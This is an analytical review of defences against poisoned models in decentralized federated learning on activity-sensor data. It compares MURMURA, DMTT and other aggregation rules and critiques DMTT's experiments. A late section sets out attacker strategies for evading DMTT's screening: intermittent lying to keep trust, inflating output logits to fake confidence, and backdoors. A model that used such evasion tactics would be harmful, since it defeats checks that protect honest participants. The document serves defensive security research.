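With six activities, total evidence of 54 gives an uncertainty of 0.1, and total evidence of 2 gives 0.75. High uncertainty is supposed to mean that the model was not trained on similar data. An ambiguous but familiar input should produce plenty of evidence, divided among several classes. This lets a device distinguish a neighbour with unsuitable data from one for which the same examples are ambiguous.

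The device runs each received model on its own held-out examples, which gives an average uncertainty $\bar u$ and an accuracy $a$. With MURMURA's standard setting, the compatibility score is

$$s = (1-\bar u)\,\frac{1+a}{2}$$

and uncertainties above 0.7 reduce it further. A model with an uncertainty of 0.1 and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.86. The cyclist's model might have an uncertainty of 0.75 and an accuracy of 20% on the walker's data, which gives 0.14.

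In DMTT, each device ranks its neighbours by a combination of compatibility, trust, link reliability and communication cost, and picks at most five. Each of them must also have a compatibility score of at least 60% of the device's own, a trust score of at least 0.25, and a model no more than five times as long as the device's own. The device gives its own model half the weight and divides the other half among the neighbours it picked. If none qualifies, it keeps its own model.

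### Uneven data without attackers

Rangwala and colleagues tested MURMURA on 30 nodes in a fixed, fully connected network without attackers. They used three sets of sensor data:

- UCI HAR: phone data for six activities, which also appeared in the original tests of BALANCE.
- PAMAP2: data for twelve activities from sensors on the hand, chest and ankle and a heart-rate monitor.
- PPG-DaLiA: pulse and motion data for eight activities.

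A parameter $\alpha$, unrelated to the trust total above, controls how unevenly the activities are divided among the nodes. At 0.1, most of a node's data come from one or two activities. Rangwala and colleagues describe 1.0 as close to IID, but Peng and colleagues call it mildly non-IID. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rule | UCI HAR, α = 1.0 | α = 0.1 | PAMAP2, α = 1.0 | α = 0.1 | PPG-DaLiA, α = 1.0 | α = 0.1 |
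|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.5 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 72.9 | 26.6 |
| BALANCE | 99.2 | 75.3 | 84.0 | 98.4 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| UBAR | 97.4 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 75.9 |
| MURMURA | 98.4 | 95.4 | 90.0 | 98.8 | 72.6 | 63.9 |

With uneven data, plain averaging lost an average of 19.3 percentage points across the three datasets, BALANCE lost 8.3, UBAR 2.6 and MURMURA 0.9. MURMURA's average loss was small partly because a gain of 8.8 points on PAMAP2 offset a loss of 8.7 on PPG-DaLiA. When the data were most uneven, UBAR scored 12 points higher than MURMURA on PPG-DaLiA. Rangwala and colleagues explain that few nodes in that dataset had compatible data, so MURMURA's strict filter left nodes training almost alone.

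Accuracy on PAMAP2 probably rose because each node was tested only on its own few activities, which it may have learned very well without neighbours. The DMTT experiments include a local-only baseline, and only a comparison with it can show whether the neighbours helped.

### DMTT's accuracy compared with training alone

In the DMTT experiments, 100 devices moved at random for 50 rounds in a square 100 units wide whose opposite edges connect. Two devices could communicate if they were less than 40 units apart, so each could reach about half of the others at any time. By a rough calculation, 13% of a device's neighbours moved out of range in each round.

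The experiments used UCI HAR and PAMAP2, divided among the devices with $\alpha = 0.5$. The split mixed data from different people, so a simulated device doesn't correspond to one wearer. Every malicious device sent a model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, along with the false list of neighbours. Accuracy is averaged over the honest devices, each tested on its own held-out data, and over the last ten rounds of three runs.

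These are the results on UCI HAR, in percent:

| Attacker share | DMTT | Local-only baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.0 | about 92 | +4 |
| 30% | 93.6 | about 92 | +1.5 |
| 50% | 88.0 | about 92 | −4 |
| 70% | 86.2 | 92 to 93 | −6 |
| 80% | 90.8 | 92.7 | −2 |

In Vaishnav and colleagues' own results, DMTT is below the local-only baseline on UCI HAR at 40% attackers and above. This contradicts their claim that DMTT is the only method to beat that baseline on both datasets at every share of attackers. The differences are fairly uncertain, since the DMTT result at 70% has a standard deviation of 6.1 points. Each device has only about 74 UCI HAR examples and holds back about 15 of them for testing.

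On PAMAP2, DMTT stayed above 82.9% at every attacker share, while the baseline ranged from 82.3% to 87.3%. Vaishnav and colleagues report that DMTT matched or exceeded the baseline throughout. If both scored lowest at the same attacker share, DMTT's gain there was only about 0.6 percentage points.

Two details of the experiments may affect these comparisons. The PAMAP2 examples are half-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. If the split was random, test windows shared measurements with training windows, which made the test easier. The paper's estimate of the computation required also implies that devices evaluate their neighbours' models on the test examples. If the code does this, DMTT has a small advantage over devices that train alone.

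Vaishnav and colleagues attribute DMTT's decline to a shortage of honest neighbours within range, but that doesn't seem to explain why it did worse than training alone. A device needs no more than five honest neighbours, and it could reach about 25 with 50% attackers and about 10 with 80%. They also report that malicious models never received weight. If so, the shortfall must come from averaging with honest devices whose data differ, or from chance. When half the devices were malicious, limits of three and seven neighbours both gave 88.6%, so devices probably seldom accepted more than three.

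Plain averaging fell to about chance, with at most 22% on UCI HAR and 6 to 10% on PAMAP2. The robust rules had mixed results:

- Krum scored 77 to 89% on UCI HAR with 10 to 30% attackers and 73 to 82% with 40 to 60%, always below the baseline. With 80% attackers, it equalled the baseline exactly in every run and beat DMTT by 2 points.
- BALANCE fell to 54% on UCI HAR with 40% attackers and to 8% with 70%. On PAMAP2 it never exceeded 17%.
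- UBAR was above the baseline on PAMAP2 with 10% attackers, at 89.4%, but averaged only 39.5% with half the devices malicious. On UCI HAR, it fell below the baseline once attackers made up more than half.

The false reports could affect only DMTT, because Krum and BALANCE don't use them and the simulated positions alone determined which devices could communicate. Vaishnav and colleagues nevertheless partly blame the reports for the failures of those two rules. Krum probably chose honest models, because a single noisy one in the average would have reduced accuracy to chance. Its losses more likely came from replacing a device's own model with models trained on other data. The exact tie at 80% suggests that devices then used none of their neighbours' models.

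BALANCE's collapse is harder to explain. In its original evaluation, it withstood random numbers with a similar spread, which a distance test should easily reject. The version in these experiments may have accepted models that the published rule would reject.

The experiments also can't show how movement itself affects robustness, because Vaishnav and colleagues compared fixed and moving networks only for plain averaging, which failed in both. They didn't run DMTT on a fixed network.

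### How easy the attackers were to recognize

The length check alone should have stopped every poisoned model. The network for UCI HAR has about 178,000 parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives a model a length of about 10 × √178,000, or 4,200. A device would accept that model only if its own were at least 840 long, which would require parameters with a typical size of about 2. Parameters in a small network like this one are usually far smaller than 1.

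The trust score can't explain the perfect screening in the first round either, because no device had had time to build up a bad record. No run had the length check, the trust score or the uncertainty check switched off, so the experiments don't show what each contributes. The listed trust settings also cover only direct confirmations and contradictions, so the tests probably didn't include corroboration by other devices.

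Sending false lists clearly set the liars apart from honest devices. With 30% attackers on UCI HAR, honest devices had an average trust of 0.986 near the end of training, while liars had 0.012. But each liar contradicted itself in every round, and leaving honest devices off its list gave it no extra influence, because the published rule for choosing neighbours uses the trust score, not the map of the network.

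*GRANITE* deals with false information that does help an attacker. In the networks it studies, nodes regularly exchange lists of contacts to find new neighbours. Malicious nodes flood these lists with their own identifiers to become neighbours of many honest nodes or surround one completely. Belal and colleagues have each node remember all the identifiers it has seen, which makes it harder for a few frequently repeated ones to dominate. Each node also adjusts how many models it filters out according to how many attackers it expects. The researchers report that training still converged with up to 30% malicious nodes, under two strong poisoning attacks and several levels of flooding.

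The convergence theory for DMTT also depends on almost perfect screening. If malicious models get any weight, the error bound grows by at least $8/\eta^2$ times the square of the disturbance they cause, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The experiments use a learning rate of 0.01, which makes that factor 80,000.

### What an adapted attacker could try

Vaishnav and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to DMTT. They could also have tried an attack other than noise without writing new code. The page for their software, the University of Melbourne's *Decentralized Federated Learning, Made Modular*, lists an attack called directed deviation alongside Gaussian noise and the false lists.

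The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to report every link truthfully and poison only the model. It then earns as much trust as an honest device. An attacker that lies about its links can still pass the check by including each recipient's name in the list it sends that recipient. Only other devices' reports could expose other lies in the list.

An attacker can regularly fail the check and still keep enough trust. Suppose it lies in two rounds out of three and each round adds one piece of evidence. With old evidence fading by 10% per round, its trust settles between 0.30 and 0.37, above the required 0.25. It also avoids the penalty for high uncertainty, which Vaishnav and colleagues expect to reduce the trust of devices that alternate between truth and lies. That penalty applies only above an uncertainty of 0.3, and this attacker's is about 0.14.

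An attacker can also manipulate the check on the model, because the attacker's own network produces the evidence. Adding 3 to every output of the last layer, before the outputs are turned into evidence, multiplies all the evidence by 20 without changing any answer. In the earlier example, this would lower the uncertainty from 0.1 to about 0.006. With MURMURA's standard setting, a model that guesses at random among six activities would then have a compatibility score of 0.58. A device whose own model has an accuracy of 95% and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0.88, so it accepts any model that scores above 0.53. The random model would rank below good honest neighbours, but the device could accept it when fewer than five of them qualify.

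A backdoor could be even more effective, because DMTT, like Sentinel's loss check, tests models only on ordinary examples. The backdoored model could also have a normal length and come from a trusted neighbour. The experiments didn't include such an attack.

*Screen Before You Fetch*, an earlier paper by Rangwala and Buyya, who also worked on DMTT, considers attackers who know how the defence works. In its protocol, nodes compare short summaries of each other's models before they download whole models. An attacker who knows how to calculate the summaries can build a harmful model whose summary looks harmless, or send a false summary. The protocol therefore makes every node commit to its model before it learns the random numbers that determine the summary, and bans nodes whose model doesn't match the summary they sent. DMTT's tests don't include comparable attacks.

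### The run on cloud machines

All the results for 100 devices come from a simulation in a single program. To check the simulation, Vaishnav and colleagues ran DMTT and plain averaging as separate processes on the Melbourne Research Cloud. Each process started its rounds by the clock, without a coordinator. They used ten nodes, of which 10, 30 or 50% were attackers, and ran each setting twice for 20 rounds.

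On the cloud, as in the simulation, plain averaging collapsed and DMTT learned. The largest gap in final accuracy between the two versions was 7 percentage points, with 30% attackers (84.5% on the cloud and 77.5% in the simulation). That gap is larger than any difference between DMTT and the local-only baseline in the main experiments, though some of it may be chance because there were so few runs and rounds.

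The cloud run shows that the protocol works without a central program. It doesn't test DMTT on moving devices with unreliable radio links, because a shared random seed again determined which nodes could communicate. The paper also states that the processes exchanged messages by a method that it elsewhere reserves for runs on a single machine. If that is correct, the processes never sent models over a network between machines.
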